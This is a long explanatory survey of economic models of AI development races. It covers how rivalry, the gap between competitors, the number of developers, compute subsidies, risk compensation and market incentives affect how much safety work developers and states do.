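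The follower's ability matters as much as its hostility. If a level-1 version ends the race only 12 percent of the time, with the same 11 percent risk of disaster, the follower's chance of winning with it drops to 1 percent. At e = 0.9 the follower then no longer gambles, and the risk is 7.8 percent whether it is behind or level. Stafford and colleagues prove more generally that a gap is more dangerous than a level race whenever e multiplied by the chance that a level-1 version ends the race exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.11 in this example. Their proof requires that the safer version carry very little risk, that the riskier one be in a middle range, and that knowledge grow either very slowly or very fast. They found the same pattern numerically over a wide range of other values.

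They compare the three situations to the end of a footrace, where runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, runners far behind give up, and runners slightly behind can win only by cheating.

The result holds in a variant of the model where an accident harms mainly the state that causes it, and in another where even the highest level of knowledge isn't perfectly safe. But when there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so they are comparing best cases. In the model, knowledge also grows at a fixed rate and at no cost, so no state leaves the race to save money, whereas firms in patent races do. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if a race could end because one side gave up, corner cutting would be worst around the time the follower was about to drop out.

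When a hostile follower is ready to gamble, the model could justify two opposite policies for a government outside the race. The government could help the follower catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the follower stops trying. A small push in either direction may leave the gap in a dangerous middle range. The same risk applies to policies meant to keep a rival behind, such as the 2022 US restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading too much into these implications and say that reducing enmity may be more effective, since it never raises the risk in their best-case equilibria. They are also wary of making the riskier version slightly safer, since that can tempt states to deploy it.

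### A pact between leader and follower

In the example with e = 0.9, the gamble raises the follower's expected payoff only from −0.88 to −0.84 but lowers the leader's from −0.09 to −0.51. A leader in that position should be willing to offer the follower a good deal for its restraint. Stafford and Trager modeled one such deal, in which the leader shares discoveries in return. They named the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

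Their model has two states that accumulate discoveries in AI. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit, which is larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. Any new discovery might also be the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach the breakthrough.

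Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or if the follower starts its own research, the pact ends for good and both act as they would without one. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing research itself, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

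Whether both states will keep to this pact depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where losing the race is very bad for the loser, the pact holds only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the follower has too good a chance of overtaking the leader and would rather race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this need for a medium-sized gap the Goldilocks effect.

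In the same example, lowering the stakes by cutting the loser's cost from 4 to 1 per period surprisingly eliminates the pact at every gap. The follower becomes easier to satisfy because it loses less by conceding the breakthrough. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, and it refuses to share even when the follower is right behind it. High stakes make the leader willing to share in exchange for restraint over a wider range of gaps.

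The effect of the gap also depends on the immediate benefit of ordinary discoveries. If the benefit is small, a wide enough gap always prevents a race, because a distant follower either accepts a deal or stops research without one. If the benefit is in a middle range and the stakes are high, the Goldilocks effect can appear. If the benefit is very large, both states want to do their own research whatever the gap, and no pact of this kind can hold.

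Paying the follower money to sit out would be simpler, and in some cases it is the only arrangement that works. But the gap keeps growing while the follower sits out. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten the leader, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that expects this will refuse the money and race while it still can. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower stays close enough to return to the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

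Cheating would be easier in practice than in the basic model, where each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager therefore tried a version in which the follower can do research in secret and is caught only if it causes an accident. The pact still holds in some cases, such as when the breakthrough is probably a long way off or accidents are likely. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, and the pact can still work if the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals.

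Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only banned them from acquiring any, and the final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Several of these countries were thought capable of building a bomb within about a decade, so the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to offer something. Most of the countries without weapons were far enough behind to accept. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but the treaty is weaker evidence for the model than it may appear. The nuclear powers already had the weapon, whereas neither state in the model has made the breakthrough. Some historians deny that the treaty was meant as an exchange, and Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

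### What the follower gains by cutting corners

These models make different predictions about close races because they rest on different assumptions about what a follower can gain by cutting corners on safety and what size of gap makes that gain largest.

Luck plays no part in the Armstrong model, so a follower that gives up enough safety to overtake the leader is certain to win. The smaller the gap, the less safety it has to give up, so a follower gains most from cutting safety when it is almost level with the leader.

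In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a shortcut offers only a chance of winning, and a state level with its rival already has nearly the same chance by safer means. Rushing would raise that state's chance of winning with a single deployment from 13 to 14 percent. For a follower one level behind, rushing raises the chance from zero to 3 percent. This gain is also small, but rushing is the follower's only way to win before it catches up, and a follower that hates losing will accept a great deal of risk for it. In this model, followers that are still capable benefit most from cutting corners.

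In both models, therefore, a follower with no hope of winning is harmless, and lower enmity makes the race safer or leaves it unchanged. The models differ on close rivals. If a developer one month behind could launch first by skipping a month of tests, and launching first would decide the race, the Armstrong model fits better and a shrinking gap makes the race more dangerous. If skipping the tests would hardly improve the odds of a developer that is already level, the greater danger comes from a developer somewhat further back that can win only by skipping them. Experiments can test part of this by observing whether people who fall behind in a race take more risks or give up.

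## How the number of competitors changes safety

A developer that joins a race lowers everyone else's chance of winning. The others might take more risks to stay ahead, or fewer because they will probably lose anyway. In the Armstrong model with no information about capabilities, where s = μ/(en), developers become less careful as more join. Later papers reach different conclusions. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two competitors are usually the worst case and that further ones make everybody more careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that more firms make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, each lab can become more or less careful as others join, depending on one assumption about the hazard.

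### What a little extra speed is worth

Suppose n equal developers compete under the ratio form with m = 1, so that each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one of them works 1 percent harder, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.25 percent in a race of two, and from 10 to about 10.09 percent in a race of ten. The gain in percentage points is about (n − 1)/n², which is the developer's own chance of winning, 1/n, multiplied by the chance that another developer wins, (n − 1)/n.

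| Developers n | Chance of winning | Gain from 1% more effort, in percentage points | Gain relative to the chance it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.67% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.80% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.90% |

As more competitors join the race, a safety shortcut adds fewer percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, but those points are a larger fraction of the chance it already had. Whether the absolute or the relative gain matters depends on what the developer puts at risk. If only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the Armstrong model, the expected harm from the shortcut falls in proportion to the developer's chance of winning. The developer's choice then depends on the relative gain, shown in the last column, so it takes less care as the number of rivals grows.

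If any developer can cause a disaster, a safety shortcut is dangerous whether or not the developer who takes it wins. As more rivals join, that danger stays roughly the same, but the shortcut adds fewer percentage points to the developer's chance of winning, so developers take more care.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

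A much simpler, invented race has the same property. Its firms split 100 units of computing power equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the units spent on speed. If it wins, the chance that its AI is safe is the fraction of its own units that it spent on safety. A safe win is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.

The industry has 100 units in total, however many firms divide them. With two firms, each spends a third of its units on speed. If one of them spent 1 percent more on speed, its chance of winning would rise by 0.5 percent of its current value, but the chance that its AI is safe would also fall by 0.5 percent, from 66.7 to 66.3 percent, so it has no reason to change. With five firms, the same step would raise a firm's chance of winning by 0.8 percent, so each firm moves units to speed until the loss of safety is just as large, which happens when 44 percent of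 its units go to speed. With ten firms, the figure is 47 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race anyway because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives much the same reason.

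An example with invented numbers shows how firms can stay in a race that they would all prefer nobody ran. Suppose the firms are equally likely to win, the winner of a safe race gets 100, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. With two firms and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. With five firms and a 40 percent chance, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of them quits, the other four carry on. Even if its exit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 38 percent, it would expect −38, because it still bears the risk and can no longer win. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this kind of pressure is one reason some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they invest billions in the technology.

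Giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can then do more safety work while also developing faster. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety when there are many firms but reduce it when there are few. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

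In this model, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed makes the race safer even though it adds a competitor, because it encourages the private firms to be more cautious. The effect of entry therefore depends on which competitors enter as well as how many.

Fudenberg and Koh classify this model and Armstrong's as static. Both therefore compare races that start with different numbers of firms and cannot show what happens when a rival enters partway through.

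### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

Polborn's 2025 model starts from a different kind of danger, one that is the same for every competitor. In 1942, for example, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and end all life. Whether that could happen depended on physics, whichever country built the bomb.

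In the model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the limits on its technology. These could be limits on a bomb's explosive yield or on how much an AI system may do on its own. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the competition that follows. But if any developer crosses a threshold that is unknown to everyone, the technology destroys them all and each gets −1. Otherwise the winner gets a prize v (which Polborn writes as π) and the losers get 0. The chance of winning follows the ratio form, with decisiveness m.

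Since one threshold applies to everyone, the total risk depends only on the developer with the loosest limits. A developer with tighter limits can raise its chance of winning by relaxing them to match, without adding any risk. So in equilibrium all developers choose the same limits, however much they fear a disaster.

The common level of looseness is stable only if no developer wants to exceed it. The developer that values the prize most has the most to gain from doing so, so its preferences alone determine which levels are stable. Suppose two developers both value winning at 0.01, a hundredth of what they would lose in a disaster. If m = 3 and the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium carries a 0.7 percent chance of disaster. If one of them values winning at 0.1 instead, the chance rises to 6.7 percent for both, even though the other's valuation has not changed.

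The number of developers enters when the most eager of them considers loosening its limits by another 1 percent. This raises its chance of winning by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points, and each point is worth v as long as there is no disaster. If P is the current probability of disaster, the step also adds P/100 to it. A disaster costs the developer 1 plus the prize it could have expected, v/n. Gain and loss are equal when

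(1 − P) × mv(n − 1)/n² = P × (1 + v/n),

which gives the odds of disaster:

P/(1 − P) = mv(n − 1) / (n(n + v)).

For a lone developer, the right-hand side is zero, so the developer takes no risk. The next table applies the formula to larger races, with m = 1 and three values of the prize.

| Developers n | v = 0.1 | v = 1 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 14.3% | 33.9% |
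| 5 | 1.5% | 11.8% | 34.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 31.0% |

When the prize is small compared with the disaster, two developers are the worst case for safety. According to Polborn, this is because a developer's own death is just as bad for it however many others die, while each extra rival makes a small loosening of limits less likely to change who wins. In ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of people affected grows.

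The result depends on the size of the prize, v. If v is large, a disaster mainly means losing a chance at the prize, and that chance is small in a crowded race. Developers then have less to protect, and adding a third or fourth developer makes the race more dangerous. Polborn proves that two developers is the worst case whenever v is at most 1. At v = 1, a developer that is sure to survive without the prize would be willing to trade that for a coin toss between the prize and the disaster. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet, which is reasonable if the disaster is human extinction. It is less obvious that a company would refuse if the disaster is a ruined market or a government ban and the prize is control of an industry. In the Armstrong model's terms, v equals e/(1 − e), so the condition is that enmity, e, is at most 0.5.

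The effect of another competitor also depends on how much it values winning. In a race between two developers that value winning at 0.01, adding a third like them lowers the risk from 0.74 to 0.66 percent. Adding one that values winning at 0.1 raises the risk to 6.1 percent, because the other two match the risk it takes. More competitors help only if no newcomer is much more reckless than the existing developers, which becomes less likely as more join.

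If decisiveness (m) is high enough, it outweighs these effects, and the only equilibrium is for all developers to abandon all limits, even if they value winning very little. With v = 0.1 and m = 30, two developers already run a 42 percent risk. The formula gives 21 percent for ten developers, but it checks only whether a developer would gain from a small change in its limits. A developer with a one in ten chance of winning might gain by loosening its limits far more than its rivals do. Limits loose enough to make that unattractive carry a risk of about 34 percent, so the larger race is still safer, but by much less than the formula implies.

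Polborn's results describe the safest equilibrium, but total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since no developer gains by being the only careful one. Polborn argues that developers would settle on the safest equilibrium, and that they would reach it if they moved one after another.

### Labs whose hazards add up

Gan models labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into research on stronger models. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Each lab brings its own computers, so a new lab does not take resources from the others.

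A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it spends more months exposed to the danger of the systems it already has. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra exposure adds to it. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. A value of 1 percent means that the month cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which raises the chance of survival by about 1 percent. In the baseline this value is higher when research is fast, so the labs moving fastest would reduce their risk most by slowing down.

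A lab accepts delay only if the saving is large enough, and Gan calls the required saving its hurdle. Suppose three labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Postponing its payoff lowers the payoff's value by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, by κ(n − 1)/n², where n is the number of labs and κ is decisiveness. With κ = 0.075, that is 0.075 × 2/9, or 1.67 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of the business that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If that business is worth 1, a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning has an expected stake of 1 + 3/3 = 2. The lower chance of winning reduces that stake by 3 × 0.0167 = 0.05, or 2.5 percent. The lab therefore loses 2.75 percent in total by arriving a month later.

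In return, the lab reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. For its third to be worth 2.75 percent, the value of a month has to be three times as much, or 8.25 percent. In general, a lab slows down only if the value of a month is at least

nr + κ(n − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry. With a prize of 3, π is 3/(3 + n), which is 0.6 for two labs, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four. Since labs speed up until the value of a month reaches their hurdle, a higher hurdle means a faster race.

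| Labs n | Cost to a lab of one month's delay | Share of the hazard that is its own | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 1/2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 1/4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into research.

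These probabilities describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The row for three labs is therefore an input. The model's result is the change when a lab joins or leaves, which is about as large as the effect of decisiveness. If a month's lead counted for half as much in a race of three, research would fall to 8 percent of computing power and the risk would fall to 49 percent, slightly lower than with two labs.

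The loss from a month's delay barely changes with the number of labs, rising from 2.50 percent with two to 2.66 percent with four. The hurdle doubles almost entirely because each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard, which follows from Gan's assumption that a given industry hazard is divided equally among the labs. Adding a lab therefore affects risk only if it changes how the labs behave. This isolates the effect of competition, but it also means that an existing lab's research becomes less dangerous as soon as a rival opens, which is hard to believe of real labs.

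Gan therefore also considers the case where each lab's hazard stays at its three-lab level. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so a lab hurries most when it has two rivals and slightly less when it has more. The part of the hurdle that varies is proportional to (n − 1)/(n(n + 3)), the same expression as in Polborn's formula with v = 3. Once a newcomer no longer makes everyone else's research safer, an individual developer responds to added rivals in the same way in both models.

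The models still give different results for total risk because Polborn's counts only the most reckless developer, whereas Gan's adds up the hazards from every lab. In Gan's model, if a fourth lab joined and all four kept their research at 50 percent, the probability of disaster would rise from 75 to 84 percent. The small slowdown caused by a fourth lab would not offset this increase. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk rises with each added lab, though Gan presents this as a numerical result for these settings, not a general rule.

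### Who enters the race

The models so far fix the number of developers in advance. In practice, a developer decides whether to compete and has to pay for its research even if it loses. Economists call this an all-pay contest.

Suppose the prize is 100 and two developers, A and B, buy units of research. A pays 10 per unit and B pays 12.5. Each developer's chance of success is 0.8 times its own units, divided by 2 plus the total units bought by both. The 2 represents the difficulty of the problem, since even a developer without rivals can fail. Each wants the best chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. A unit of research then brings in 80/(2 + total units) on average, so A breaks even when the total is 6 units and B when it is 4.4. If A buys 6 units, any unit B bought would bring in less than 10 and cost 12.5, so B stays out.

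However many developers there are, only those with the best combination of costs and prospects take part. Building AGI is expensive, so few developers may be able to join a race that has a single winner. If several developers tie for the best combination, however, any number of them can divide the 6 units, and cost alone does not limit how many take part.

The result also depends on what the leading developer wants. If A cares about profit instead of its chance of winning, it would buy only 2 units if it were alone. That leaves room for B, and in equilibrium A buys 1.28 units and B buys 3.12, so the less efficient developer now does most of the research. A prize for second place also makes entry more attractive, because each developer can spend more before it expects to lose money.

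Developers in this example don't choose how much to invest in safety, so it can explain how many of them race but not how careful they are. If high costs kept the race to two developers, that would be good for safety in Gan's model but usually bad for it in Polborn's.

### One shared threshold or many separate accidents

Whether Polborn's or Gan's version fits AI depends on what a disaster would be like. Polborn's fits a danger that depends on one unknown fact, such as how much independence any highly capable AI can have before people lose control of it. If the least cautious developer has given its AI a certain amount of independence without harm, others that give theirs no more than that add no risk. Gan's fits accidents that happen separately, such as a failed test at one lab or a theft from another. Ten careful developers then have more opportunities for an accident than two equally careful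 ones. Both kinds of danger could exist at once, so a new developer might increase the second without changing the first.

Another question about any newcomer is where its resources come from. Splitting one company into two divides the same computers and staff, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, while a company that enters with its own money and chips adds to the total, as in Gan's model.

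| Model | Who can cause a disaster | Are resources fixed? | What an added competitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner | No shared pool; each developer has its own capability | Makes developers less careful and usually raises the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firm that reaches AGI | Yes, firms divide one industry pool | Moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk |
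| Polborn | Any developer, but only the most reckless one counts | No pool; looser limits cost nothing directly | Lowers the risk beyond two, if the prize is small and the newcomer is no more reckless than the others |
| Gan, industry hazard divided among labs | Any lab, each with 1/n of the hazard | No, each lab brings its own computers | Speeds up every lab and raises the risk, up to a ceiling |
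| Gan, hazard of each lab held fixed | Any lab, and the hazards add up | No, each lab brings its own computers | Slows each lab slightly beyond three, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated |

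## When safety becomes cheaper or helps to sell the product

In every race model described so far, safety slows a developer down, and in the Armstrong model the size of this trade-off is fixed. In practice, safety research can reduce how much speed a developer loses for a given level of safety, and customers who prefer safer products may make up for part of the loss. Either change would make a race safer if developers otherwise behaved as before, but they may respond to a smaller trade-off by going faster.

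### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. Stafford and colleagues find it in their model of a race between two states, where each state can deploy either the most capable version of a technology it can build or a weaker version it understands better. In one example, they hold the weaker version's chance of causing a disaster at 5 percent per deployment and vary the most capable version's chance. The next table gives the model's solution with their values for a race in which the follower starts one level behind.

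| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | Risk of the whole race, e = 0.3 | Risk of the whole race, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

At e = 0.3, a safety program that cuts the danger of the most capable version from 25 to 15 percent raises the risk of the whole race from 3.7 to 16 percent. When the danger is 25 percent, both states wait, and if the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Below about 20 percent, both would deploy the most capable version if the follower caught up, so the leader deploys its weaker version at once to finish the race before that happens. Below about 17 percent, both states deploy their most capable version immediately.

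From that point on, neither state has a more reckless option left, so every further improvement lowers the risk. But in this example the risk never falls back to 3.7 percent, because the most capable version is always more dangerous than the weaker one.

At e = 0.6, the same reduction in danger from 25 to 15 percent lowers the risk from 26.7 to 16 percent. States that hate losing this much already use the most capable version when its danger is 25 percent, so making it safer doesn't change their choice. Safety research is therefore more likely to increase the risk between mild rivals than between bitter ones, although for any given technology, a race between mild rivals is never more dangerous than one between bitter rivals.

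Stafford and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen when the two states are level, if the weaker version carries little risk and its effectiveness is in a middle range. They rely on numerical calculations for the case where one state leads and the other follows. The jumps are sudden because each state has only two or three options. With a continuous range of versions, behavior would probably shift more gradually.

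Stafford and colleagues use fully autonomous weapons as their practical example. Major military powers have held back from fielding these weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade a government that they are now safe enough to use. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on the safety of a less powerful version that states might use instead. To follow this advice, researchers would have to know roughly how safe a government needs the weapons to be before it will field them, and governments have reasons to hide that.

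### Labs that spend their safety gains on speed

Gan finds a milder form of risk compensation among AI labs by calculating what happens if every lab must use more than the usual 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. In this calculation, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share used for safety, so raising that share fivefold makes safety learning 1.62 times as fast.

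| Share of computing power for safety | Share the racing labs put into capability research | Risk in the race | Risk if all labs adopt the research share that is best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

According to Gan's equations, raising the safety share to 25 percent would have cut the risk to about 46 percent if the labs had kept research at 50 percent. But the labs speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction. They speed up because better safety research leaves less hazard for a month's delay to remove, while the threshold that the delay has to meet stays at 8.3 percent.

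At a 25 percent safety share, the labs put the rest of their computing power into research and serve no customers. No real company would do this, but it happens in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. For the same reason, the model cannot show how much safety research a lab would choose to do, since a lab that gains nothing from customers would move the computing power that serves them into safety without losing anything.

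Safety research could also become more productive without using more computing power. Gan calls the knowledge gained from a month of this research the "safety yield".

| Safety yield, compared with the baseline | Risk if research stays at 50% | Share the racing labs put into research | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
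| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

At 1.25 times the baseline yield, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. For the higher yields in the table, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. A lower yield also makes the labs race at full speed, because they then learn too little by waiting to justify the delay.

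Better safety lowers the risk in every case Gan calculates, unlike in the example by Stafford and colleagues. Gan's labs respond to each improvement by going somewhat faster, while the states in that example abandon a fairly safe option for a much more dangerous one.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of extra computing power for safety, customer services and capability research, for a single lab under a regulator. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the lab uses more of the extra safety budget early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. Slowing research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. These figures assume that the regulator can hold the lab's research to the plan, but competing labs would be free to speed up.

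### The White House Accord in Gan's model

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies that develop AI or make its chips signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

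The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work. According to the tables above, if the audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a binding rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. Even if a law made the accord's four layers compulsory, each lab would still choose its own speed.

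Gan does not model how well the audits would work, and auditors in the model cannot stop a lab. If failing an audit could delay a training run, audits would affect speed directly, and Gan's conclusion would be too pessimistic.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Governments can influence the price of computing power (compute) through taxes, subsidies and export controls, and cloud companies can offer discounts to the AI developers they favor. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how these prices affect safety. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

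performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent chance of disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

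When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lower price lets a developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster double the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance rises by 41 percent. If θ = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 8.5 percent, because the extra safety work more than offsets the added risk from the stronger system. If θ = 2, the chance rises to 13.6 percent. Developers would also change how they divide their compute between safety and performance, but this does not reverse the result in the cases that Jensen and colleagues solved.

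Making compute more expensive for everyone is therefore a good safety policy only when the safety tax is high. Whether it helps or harms safety depends on θ, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate for real AI systems. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of limiting computing power depends instead on the number of firms.

A subsidy for one developer changes the gap between it and its rivals as well as its budget. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, but if it is large enough, the chance of disaster approaches zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend its subsidized compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that wanted better AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, would keep spending on performance even without rivals.

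For moderate subsidies, the best recipient depends on the safety tax. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other at raising performance, and let one of them buy compute at half price. When the safety tax is fairly high, helping the stronger developer is better, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. When the tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a wider gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners. When the tax is very high, subsidizing neither is best.

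Subsidizing the more careful developer does not always improve safety. If one developer believes that safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the more worried one. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, that subsidy can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that differ in how much they would lose in a disaster. There it is often better to subsidize the one with less to lose, because it cuts more corners under pressure and an advantage relieves that pressure. The developer with more to lose stays fairly careful even when it is behind.

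Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values. They have not proved the patterns, which they describe as "robust observations about the model's behavior".

### Buyers who pay for safety

The safety tax can also be negative, meaning that a stronger system is easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may happen when buyers accept only safe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines such a market, where accidents cost the companies that sell the product.

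In Tsoy's supply chain, one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that might use it for a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves them money, but its mistakes, such as bad legal advice about a cancellation, can damage an agency's reputation or lead to a fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers.

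An agency keeps buying safety data until the next example would cost more than it saves. If doubling the data halves the cost of accidents, the amount an agency buys is proportional to the square root of how strongly its profit depends on that cost. Competition strengthens this dependence, because an agency with lower costs can take customers from its rivals. With four agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the dependence is twice as strong for one agency as for the industry as a whole, so each agency buys about 41 percent more safety data than would maximize their combined profit.

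When safety helps to sell the product, self-interested businesses invest more in it to win customers from each other, whereas developers in the race models cut safety to beat each other to the prize.

An additional competitor does not always make the product safer. If the market stays the same size, each agency has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. In the same example, each of four agencies buys about an eighth less safety data than each of two would. Tsoy finds that adding competitors can lower the total safety investment behind each agency's product when there are few competitors, and raise it when there are many, because the provider then has enough customers to do the safety work itself.

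The provider may do too little training, because its training benefits every agency but it receives only part of this benefit through its fees. Suppose it captures half the gain from each bargain as a flat subscription, and the value of its data to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. Then, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so their chatbots are no less safe, but each agency does work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

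In Tsoy's main model, competition between travel agencies raises safety, but there is only one AI provider. Race models are about competition between the companies that build the AI. In a sketch with several providers, competition lowers the fees and leaves safety investment unchanged, as long as it is costly for agencies to switch providers. So the model gives no reason to expect that a race between AI developers would make their AI safer. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that nobody gains by launching first, which rules out the trade-off that drives race models.

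### Reliability and catastrophic risk

Tsoy's argument fits failures that hurt the buyer, such as wrong answers, failed bookings or car crashes, because the buyer notices them and can switch to a competitor. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers of AI could judge safety this well, but a business that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a good reason to learn how.

The incentive weakens when other people bear the harm. If an agency in the earlier example paid only a tenth of what its accidents cost, it would buy about a third as much safety data as it would if it paid the full cost. Fines can restore part of the incentive. Tsoy finds that new liability for the provider raises safety investment when training can prevent most of the accidents, but that dividing existing liability between the provider and the agencies changes only the fees.

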